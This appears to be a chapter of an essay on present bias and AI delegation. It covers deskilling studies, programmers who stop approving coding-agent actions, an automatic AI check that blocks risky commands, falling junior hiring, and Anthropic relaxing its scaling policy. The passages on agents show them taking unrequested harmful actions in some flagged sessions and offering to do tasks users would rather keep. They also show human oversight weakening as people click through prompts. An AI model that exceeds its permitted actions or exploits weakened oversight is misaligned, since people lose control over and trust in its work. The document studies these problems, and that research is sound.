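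In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran an experiment with 704 people using an AI assistant that gave guidance on fraction problems by default and a full solution only on explicit request. In a later test without AI, people who had practised with the assistant solved 62 per cent of the problems, compared with 65 per cent for people who had practised alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real loss. Fewer than 40 per cent of those with this assistant ever asked for a full solution. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61 per cent said they had used AI mainly to get answers.

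Maier and colleagues also tried two ways of discouraging requests for full answers. Some participants saw a short message after every problem about how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. They asked for full answers on 13 per cent of problems instead of 18 per cent, and solved 67 per cent of the test instead of 62 per cent. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, but 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no clear effect on either measure. If present bias were behind the requests, an immediate reward for effort should work at least as well as a message about future skill. However, the points were worth no money, and the results don't rule out a moderate effect. The results fit better with the explanation that people didn't notice how much they had handed over, although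 the chess students apparently did notice.

The harmful designs all offer a finished answer at the moment when a learner would otherwise have to think. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that, because people choose how to use AI, comparing those who ask for answers with those who ask for hints might only separate weak students from strong ones. Better evidence comes from six experiments listed by Contractor and Reyes, in which researchers steered a random group of learners away from taking answers. In four of the six, those learners did better on later tests. One experiment involved about 1,000 students in high-school mathematics classes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their practice work by 48 per cent but lowered their exam results by 17 per cent, and that a version that gave hints written by teachers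 avoided much of the loss.

Players who trained with chess computers gained about 11 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures a player's strength relative to others, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They played against the computer and did their own thinking, and contests banned its use.

What the learner gains by taking the answer also matters. Contractor and Reyes's students could not go home early if ChatGPT wrote the essay, so delegating it saved effort but little time, whereas delegating ordinary homework saves both. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports that students' average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes within six months of starting to use AI. Their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent, while the full effect on entrance exams took about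 two years to appear. The study compared students who had started using AI with those who hadn't yet, so other differences between them could explain part of this. But if the figures are roughly right, students save 19 minutes per assignment now and can easily overlook how much less they are learning until it is too late to study more.

Students may be less tempted to ask an AI for the move if help costs them more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. They also seemed to improve less than people who had no AI, though the evidence for this was weak.

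### Why skill matters for control

Nobody needs to control a game of chess against a computer, but a person who hands other tasks to AI may later have to check its work, overrule it or do the tasks without help. All of these take some of the skill that practice builds.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, but it still takes some skill. A person can be slow at adding fractions and still confirm that a sum is right, but not without ever having learned how to add them. A weak chess player who sees the engine's move can't tell whether it is the best one and has to trust the engine. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment in which professional software engineers learned to use a new code library. Those who learned with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it and did not finish significantly faster. They would presumably also be worse at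 spotting a mistake in code that used the library.

That last step is an inference. In the chess and fraction experiments the help was reliable, so participants never had to catch an error. Most of these experiments also measured skill that people failed to gain rather than skill they lost. Even the chess students with the button improved by 30 per cent. Maier and colleagues cite one study in which experts may have lost skill. After months of working with AI, experienced doctors found fewer growths in the bowel than before when they examined patients without it. That study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the decline.

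People safely rely on work they couldn't do themselves. A hospital manager oversees surgeons without being able to operate, but can ask another surgeon whether an operation went well. That check fails if the other surgeons have lost the skill. People could still judge the work by its results where those are clear, as in chess. Results are much less clear when an AI system decides benefit claims, because a wrongly refused claim can look exactly like a rightly refused one.

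Losing skill also makes a task harder to take back, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill and delegation it leads people to delegate still more. They may not realise how much skill they have lost. In the experiment with logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they did alone afterwards. Anyone who uses their results with AI to judge how well they could manage without it will be too confident, and will see little reason to start practising again.

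An organisation can make the same mistake. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a three-month experiment in which AI improved the drafts of practising patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. A law firm that looked only at the drafts would think its juniors were learning the job. It might find out otherwise only when the seniors retired and someone else had to judge whether an AI system's draft was sound. If it had stopped hiring juniors, it might find out sooner.

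## Programmers who stopped approving each action of an AI agent

Programmers have let AI systems act for them more than most people have, and the records of how they did it are unusually detailed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a login page can watch it search the files, edit several of them, run the tests and try again, often over dozens of steps.

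Before a step that could do damage, the agent may show a permission prompt naming the command it is about to run or the file it is about to change. The programmer then allows or refuses the step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that in March 2026 Claude Code, the company's coding agent, still asked before every command and file change by default. Reading a prompt takes a few seconds of attention now, while skipping it risks a deleted database later, so programmers who stop reading look at first like people with present bias.

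### From every action to none

In early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Users had to change the settings to do this, so it was an active choice. Some of the increase may have occurred because programmers who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

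Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for less experienced users. (A turn is the work an agent does between an instruction and its next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but watching is much lighter supervision than approving each step. Experienced users let about nine turns in ten run to the end, and people often interrupted only to supply missing technical details or because the agent was slow. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

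By the summer, users approved 97 per cent of the prompts they still saw, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. By June, half the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

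On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Another AI model now reviews the agent's actions, allows the safe ones and blocks the risky ones. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large companies could choose whether to switch. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. People often keep default settings, so the figures from before August are better evidence of what programmers wanted.

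### How much the prompts protected people

To compare the automatic check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

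The testers added very little to what the check caught. They stopped only 6 commands that it would have allowed, so people and check together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who approve prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

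These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have checked commands less carefully than programmers whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic concedes that the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the tester study suggests that few people do.

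### Why people clicked through

Present bias could explain why someone skips a prompt that they would have wanted to read. Suppose that reading a prompt carefully takes 10 seconds, and that the damage from a dangerous command takes ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to repair. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading a prompt saves 3.6 seconds on average, so it is not worth reading. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, reading saves 36 seconds. Even a person with a β of 0.75, who values that later saving at 27 seconds, should read the prompt. At that β, present bias changes the decision only when between one command in 3,600 and one in 2,700 is dangerous.

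The example assumes that a person who reads the prompt always spots the danger. If careful reading catches only one in six dangerous commands, the 36 seconds shrink to 6, and even a person with no present bias would skip the prompt.

Users' responses to plans are also evidence against present bias. They rejected plans 13 times as often as single actions, even though a plan usually takes longer to read than a one-line command. People who mainly wanted to save effort would have approved plans without reading them too. Plans may be wrong more often, and even an impatient person has a reason to read a plan, because a bad one can waste the next hour. But the contrast shows that the same product can get people to make real decisions when there is something to decide.

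Standing rules that approve future commands are even harder to explain by present bias. A person with present bias would click through today's prompts and leave them on for the future, but programmers who write these rules spend effort now to save effort later. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" in the middle of a task also gets immediate relief, so present bias might explain that choice.

Trust explains much of this behaviour. If nearly all commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, so an approval rate of 97 per cent does not by itself show carelessness. People who know more about a task also hand over more of it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 400,000 sessions, using Claude models to rate how well each user understood the task. An instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with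 5 for a novice. Novices reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, while users from intermediate to expert level did so in 28 to 33 per cent. The people who delegated most also had better results, which would probably not be the case if laziness were driving the handover.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and warn that repeated approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or haste instead of growing trust. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others approved without much thought because they were in a rush to deliver. Such haste is not necessarily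 a sign of present bias, because a deadline set by an employer or client can make anyone hurry.

The approval prompts may never have given programmers much control. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found that prompts were both too frequent and too uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, and even a programmer who reads all of it can't tell from it what the script will do.

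Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users could barely influence. Someone who turns the prompts off may still want control, but in a different form.

Trust and poor prompts together therefore explain the figures better than present bias does. The tester study mainly suggests that the prompts were a weak safeguard, since testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session. Present bias with a constant β doesn't predict the later fall in the share they caught, from 17 to 5 per cent. Testers also had no later loss to discount when they approved a dangerous command, because the test environment belonged to somebody else.

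### What would show present bias

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to a test, though its participants did not work in software. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of these 7 actions, far more than the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's study. An unwanted lounge pass is easier to recognise than a dangerous command, and there were only 18 prompts. But the difference fits the idea that people use prompts well when they are few and in plain language.

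Another group of 35 people first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" and only 16 were "never". This group stopped fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who had to approve each action, mostly because its members said yes when the assistant asked.

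Before setting any rules, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle some examples. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later had to decide whether to approve a similar unwanted action. They approved it in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once.

This looks like the reversal that present bias predicts, but there are simpler explanations. The early question was about any optional extra the assistant might buy, while the later prompt offered travel insurance for $12, which some people may have found reasonable. No real money or private messages were at stake. The session took about 11 minutes on average, so little time passed between planning and acting. Yan notes that the study can't show why people changed their minds.

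The popularity of "ask" is also ambiguous. A sophisticated person who expected to give in would have chosen "never". For private information, that rule would have blocked only unwanted actions, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". A naive person would choose "ask", but so would someone without present bias who wanted to see the assistant's request before deciding.

A better experiment would ask programmers on Monday how they want to supervise an agent on Thursday, when it will change a live database. On Thursday, in the middle of the work, they could change their choice. People with present bias would drop the careful review they had chosen, while people who trusted the agent would choose light supervision on both days. Between the two choices, the agent should do nothing that changes how much the programmers trust it. The researchers could also offer to lock Monday's choice, and see who accepted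 and later tried to undo it.

Anthropic could look for something similar in its records of users who have deliberately kept manual approval as their default. If they often turn approval off halfway through a task and restore it the next morning, it would be reasonable to suspect present bias. If they turn it off once and never go back, they have probably changed their minds.

### Why a provider might choose a different level of autonomy

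Users choose only among the settings a company offers, and the company has its own reasons for offering them. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) models a provider whose AI products differ in price, in how much the AI system may do alone, and in the tools for guiding it.

In the model, a task is worth 1 to a user who does it herself and x if an AI system does it without errors. The value of x is always above 1 but differs between users. If errors are expected to cost L, the user gains from handing the task over only when

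$$x - L > 1$$

The model assumes, however, that the AI system offers to do a task whenever x − L is greater than 0, because its objective includes the quality of the result but not what the user would have gained by keeping the task. If x is 1.5 and L is 0.8, the system offers even though the task is worth 0.7 if the system does it and 1 if the user does. The user can't see how reliable the system is on that particular task, so she accepts its offers if they are good enough on average, including offers to do some tasks she would rather have kept.

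A provider may also allow less autonomy than users want. If its cheap product could do almost everything, customers who would have paid for its expensive one would buy the cheap one instead. The provider therefore has a reason to limit the cheap product's autonomy even when more would be feasible and legal. Caro-Burnett compares this to the way companies deliberately lower the quality of a cheaper version of a product.

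None of these users has present bias, so people can delegate too much without it. Present bias could make this problem worse if the errors cause harm only later.

One possible remedy, based on the model, does not depend on users' self-control. If the provider judged its AI system partly by what users gain from doing a task themselves, the system would offer to do less, and users could be better off at the same price. For instance, a system for reviewing hospital claims could get credit for leaving a claim to a human reviewer who would handle it better.

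The model only partly fits the August change. It does not include default settings, and Anthropic did not raise the limit on what Claude Code could do, since users could already turn off every prompt. Anthropic said it made the change for safety and to reduce interruptions. The company reports that business users of the automatic check complete about 25 per cent more batches of code changes, although the most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted it first. A provider has commercial reasons to want that extra output, whether or not its customers understand the code.

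### What programmers lose with the prompt

Programmers lose most of their coding practice when an agent starts writing the code, before they stop approving each action, because clicking "allow" on a single line teaches them very little. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their files, and half with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

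How students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. The 7 who accepted changes file by file got 78 per cent of the questions right, while the 6 who accepted them automatically by typing their next request got 62 per cent. Both groups were tiny, and the first had known more at the start. Even the first group scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot. Reviewing code is therefore a poor substitute for writing it, but programmers who stop reviewing may still learn less about the system.

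Present bias explains this loss more plausibly than it explains the abandoned prompts, because the benefit of understanding code comes later and programmers seem to know what they are giving up. One student rarely reviewed the agent's work despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Students rated their own understanding lower with the agent and still preferred it. However, they had no plans to keep the game, and nobody had told them they would have to extend it, so ignoring the long run was reasonable.

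Professionals have more reason to care whether they understand the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an experiment with at most 35 participants, found that AI tools sped up the work but slowed later bug finding, and that developers generally knew they understood the code less well. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting working code before they could explain or safely change it. When it broke, some had the agent fix it because nobody understood the code well enough to do so. These developers may have meant to study the code later, as a person with present bias would, or they may have judged that they would never need to. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask developers what they plan to do at the time they accept the code, then check whether they go back to it.

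Programmers still make more of the decisions than the approval figures suggest. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, they made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. They also reject two plans in five, which suggests that they still think about the plans they are shown. But judging a plan takes knowledge of the system, and people used to learn much of this by working out the details themselves. As that knowledge fades, they may start approving plans as readily as they once approved commands.

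Turning the prompts back on takes one keyboard shortcut, so procrastination should rarely stop programmers from doing it. They would need much longer to recover the ability to use the prompts well. Claude Code still returns to manual approval when the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A programmer who has not looked at a command for months would then have to judge the cases that the automatic check could not settle. Over half of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. Such a record could help programmers catch up, as could other designs that support human overseers.

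## Firms that hire fewer beginners

Someone who never gets a first job has no skill to recover, unlike a programmer who has stopped writing code. Beginners used to learn from the routine work firms gave them, such as checking contracts or cleaning data. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for contract review by a first-year lawyer. This covers the lawyer's salary while they learn. If an AI system reviews the contracts, the firm saves the salary now, but in ten years it will have fewer experienced lawyers who can check the AI system's work or do it themselves if it is wrong.

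Firms may need more people who can supervise automated systems. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which workers spent more of their time on this kind of supervision. Some executives see the danger of cutting junior jobs. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, who called it "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" to fire juniors because AI can do their jobs.

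### How far hiring has fallen

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81).

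The gap has widened from 15 per cent in July 2025, by the same measure. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported 13 per cent after adjusting for changes at each firm. Nothing comparable happened to older workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. The fall among the young was steepest in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, and there was no such pattern where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

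Firms brought this about by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. A dismissed worker can protest, but an applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether AI was a factor, so this kind of handover is unlikely to provoke much resistance.

Government records show a similar decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But the fall is much harder to see in a large national household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 2 percentage points in the survey, which could be chance, and 13 points in the payroll data. The payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

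In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people who had no degree. This is reassuring about jobs but less so about training, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café is employed but isn't learning to be an analyst.

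### AI, interest rates or over-hiring?

The strongest objection to blaming AI is that job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to it peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, as Iscenko and Curto Millet point out in *Looking for the Ladder*. The US Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates that March. Both economists work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone who blames AI still has to explain those dates.

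They also show how a general hiring freeze can look as though it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and hires and dismisses nobody for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses a quarter of its members because nobody replaces those who turn 26. The older groups still gain workers who age into them. In the advertisements, junior and senior vacancies did fall roughly together.

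Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates don't explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the gap between the most and least exposed groups at 18 per cent. Their measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Using a different method, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline to interest rates.

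Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic is another suspected cause, Fortune (2026) reports. It can't be the main one, because the gap hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, halving the gap to 9 per cent. Graduates may be having a few bad years for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, or AI may be best at what graduates learn from books.

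A one-time cut in hiring could also have kept the gap widening long after interest rates peaked, so the widening is weaker evidence that AI is the cause than it seems. The age group spans four years, so if firms cut their intake in 2022 and kept it at the lower level, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds they employ would keep falling until 2026, as each smaller intake replaced a larger one.

Similar declines in earlier recessions are another reason for caution. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, apply today's ranking of exposed industries to those recessions. Young workers' employment in the exposed industries, relative to other industries and to older workers, fell by about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession, compared with 16 per cent recently. Language models played no part in the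 first two declines. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and they don't seem to have lost them this time.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the résumés of 65 million American workers to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, and finds that junior hiring slowed in the adopters. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no such effect. Firms that adopt AI early probably differ from the rest in other ways as well, so such a comparison may not isolate the effect of AI.

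AI probably explains some of the fall, and more of the recent part than the early part. In their February reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. This timing fits AI better than a collapse within months of ChatGPT's release would, because companies need time to reorganise work around a new tool. But the adjusted estimates have since become more sensitive to how the researchers set up the analysis, and nobody can yet reliably estimate AI's share of the decline.

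Some firms that hire fewer beginners may not have handed anything over to AI. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* distinguishes employers who replace juniors with AI from employers who don't hire because they are too unsure of the future, partly because of AI. Employers in the second group may be right to wait.

### Why a firm can act as if it had present bias

A firm's managers can give extra weight to the present on its behalf, even though the firm itself doesn't put off dull work as a person does. A trainee's wages reduce this quarter's profit. The skill the trainee gains doesn't appear in the accounts, so investors who see the saving from cutting the post can't easily see the loss.

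Managers who expect to leave soon have even less reason to hire beginners. A manager with a 15 per cent chance of leaving each year has only about a 27 per cent chance of still being there in eight years, when the shortage of experienced staff begins to hurt the firm. This risk of leaving acts like ordinary impatience (δ), but a quarterly profit target works more like present bias (β).

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and asked what their company might do if it was about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80 per cent said it might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Such a firm could sincerely budget for ten trainee posts in January and cancel them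 in March. That resembles present bias, but the shortfall is also new information, and a patient firm short of cash might cancel the posts too.

Bonuses don't seem to be the main motive. Only 40 per cent of the executives agreed that meeting targets mattered because employees got bonuses for it, while 77 per cent cited managers' reputation. "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," one of them said. Executives may, however, have found it easier to admit to worrying about their reputation than about their pay. Investors have a reason to judge a missed target harshly. Most companies can find the money to hit a target if they try, so a company that misses one looks as if it has already used up its reserves. Executives then have to hit the target because everyone else does, even if none of them has poor self-control.

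If targets are the cause, paying managers over longer periods might help less than hoped. Companies could stop issuing quarterly forecasts, since the executives who gave more of them worried more about the consequences of missing a target. They could also publish how many beginners they train and how many stay, so investors would notice a cut.

The damage the targets do is harder to estimate. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, judge that companies destroy more value in this way than was lost in the big frauds of the time. But executives' answers about an imaginary quarter are a poor basis for a total, and targets may also do some good by stopping managers from wasting money. The survey is two decades old and its question did not mention trainees. A direct test would compare listed companies with private ones that do the same work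 but have no analysts' forecasts to meet. If targets reduce junior hiring, the listed companies should have cut it more.

### A patient firm that stops training

Firms have another reason to neglect training, regardless of how they weigh the future. A firm that trains someone in skills useful elsewhere may lose that worker to a rival, which then benefits without having paid for the training. Economists call this the training externality. Garicano argues that beginners' routine work used to limit the problem because it paid for their training before they could leave.

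Suppose that employing and teaching a beginner costs a firm 100, and the beginner's routine work earns it 95, so training has a net cost of 5. Once trained, the person is worth 50 more than their wages to whichever firm employs them. Half of all trainees leave for rivals, so the firm expects a benefit of 25 and hires the beginner. Now an AI system takes over much of the routine work, and what remains for the beginner earns only 70. The net cost of training rises to 30 while the expected benefit stays at 25, so the firm stops hiring, even though training would create 50 in value. The firm does this without present bias or any discounting of future benefits (its β and δ are both 1).

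If all firms kept training, each would lose half its trainees to rivals and hire as many from them, so each would get 50 for every 30 it spent. But a firm that stops training can still hire its rivals' trainees, and it comes out 5 ahead per post. Once every firm has stopped, there are no trained people left to poach.

A firm that kept all its trainees but had a β of 0.5 would also value the 50 at 25 and make the same cut. It would gain from a rule that bound it alone, such as a training budget that managers can't cut in a bad quarter. The patient firm would want a rule that also bound its rivals.

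AI doesn't always discourage firms from training beginners. Garicano and Rayo argue in *Training in the Age of AI* that its effect depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who is only just better than the AI system. If AI made the trained person in the example worth 70 instead of 50, the firm would expect 35 and keep training.

The beginner could also save the post by accepting a pay cut of slightly more than 5. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why this doesn't always work. Beginners have little money, and can't borrow against a skill that no lender could seize. Their pay can't fall below zero, and in practice it stops falling well above that. They have only their labour to offer, and AI makes it less valuable. In Ide's model, the loss can occur without showing up in employment figures, because the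 number of beginners in work can stay the same while some of them move from the best experts to weaker ones and learn less.

Friebel and colleagues show that forward-looking firms may freeze junior hiring even if AI leaves the long-run balance between juniors and seniors unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm has 100 tasks, and that 10 seniors do 6 each and 10 juniors do 4 each. Every year a tenth of the seniors leave and a tenth of the juniors replace them. AI then lets each senior do 9 tasks, so the seniors cover 90 and the firm needs only 2.5 juniors for the other 10. With so few juniors to promote, the number of seniors falls and the firm needs more juniors again, about 7 after five years. It eventually has 7.7 of each. People who looked for work in the first few years have missed their chance, but the flow of juniors into senior jobs recovers.

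Training beginners pays off for a firm only if it will still need seniors later. AI is improving quickly, and a firm may expect it to do the seniors' work too by the time today's beginners would be ready. If the firm is right, it has no commercial reason to train anyone, however patient it is. That could still be bad for everybody else, because fewer people outside the AI companies would be able to tell when the systems were wrong.

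### Who would pay for beginners

If high interest rates caused the fall in junior hiring, lower rates would revive it without any policy on AI. If firms hire fewer beginners because rivals poach them once they are trained, the remedy is to share the cost of training. In the example, a subsidy of slightly more than 5 per trainee would be enough. Garicano points to Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs for some certified training, and suggests that competing firms could also train people jointly. In the United States, Medicare has long helped hospitals pay for junior doctors' posts in a similar way.

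If employers see no use for a skill, it takes a rule rather than a subsidy to keep people in practice. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, for example, but the rules still require pilots to show in regular simulator checks that they can handle the aircraft themselves, including after an engine fails. Neither an airline nor its rivals can drop the checks to save money in a bad quarter.

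## An AI company that promised to pause

An airline can't drop its pilots' simulator checks to save money, because a regulator requires them. Anthropic imposed a comparable rule on itself in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to stop training and releasing more capable AI models if its safeguards were not good enough for them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to do this and that 11 others have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

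Anthropic made its plan to pause when the sacrifice was far off and gave it up as the sacrifice drew near, which appears to fit what present bias predicts. Anthropic explains the change differently, saying that pausing alone would have let less careful rivals take the lead.

### The promise and its escape clause

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company needed a stricter set of safeguards before it could go further. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to work them out once it knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without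 adequate safeguards.

The promise had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 it was very narrow. Anthropic could loosen its own rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version of the policy, published in October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The original emergency might never have happened, but a less careful rival was quite likely to reach the same threshold. Williams and Freund conclude that all the policy's commitments had become conditional in principle.

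The idea of such a clause came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop this kind of policy in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes METR's original proposal. Under it, a company using the clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, which an executive might well have found harder than pausing.

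Anthropic also relaxed several smaller requirements. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and it then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded from this security requirement were those working for a state.

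The company had a reason for each change. Rushing tests made them worse, and few employees could have stolen a model anyway. But each version looked like a small step from the one before it, much as each shock did in Milgram's experiments. Of the changes, the one on insiders comes closest to relaxing a requirement just as it fell due.

### What the promise achieved

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. The main ones were classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. The company also limited how much data could leave its systems, which makes a model harder to steal.

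Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have protected its models this well without the policy. Many departments had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and get outside partners to run the same checks. Some of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Having a published goal that the leadership supported settled many of the arguments.

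This is an employee's judgement of his own company, but he does have criticisms. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort, and he worries that the focus on stolen models drew attention away from routine security. He also doubts that the threat of a pause had much effect, and thinks staff mostly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public goal. That is hard to check, because until 2026 missing a goal always risked both a pause and embarrassment.

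### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards but turned its more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow on its own. It replaced the old promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals and a Risk Report every three to six months on how dangerous its models were.

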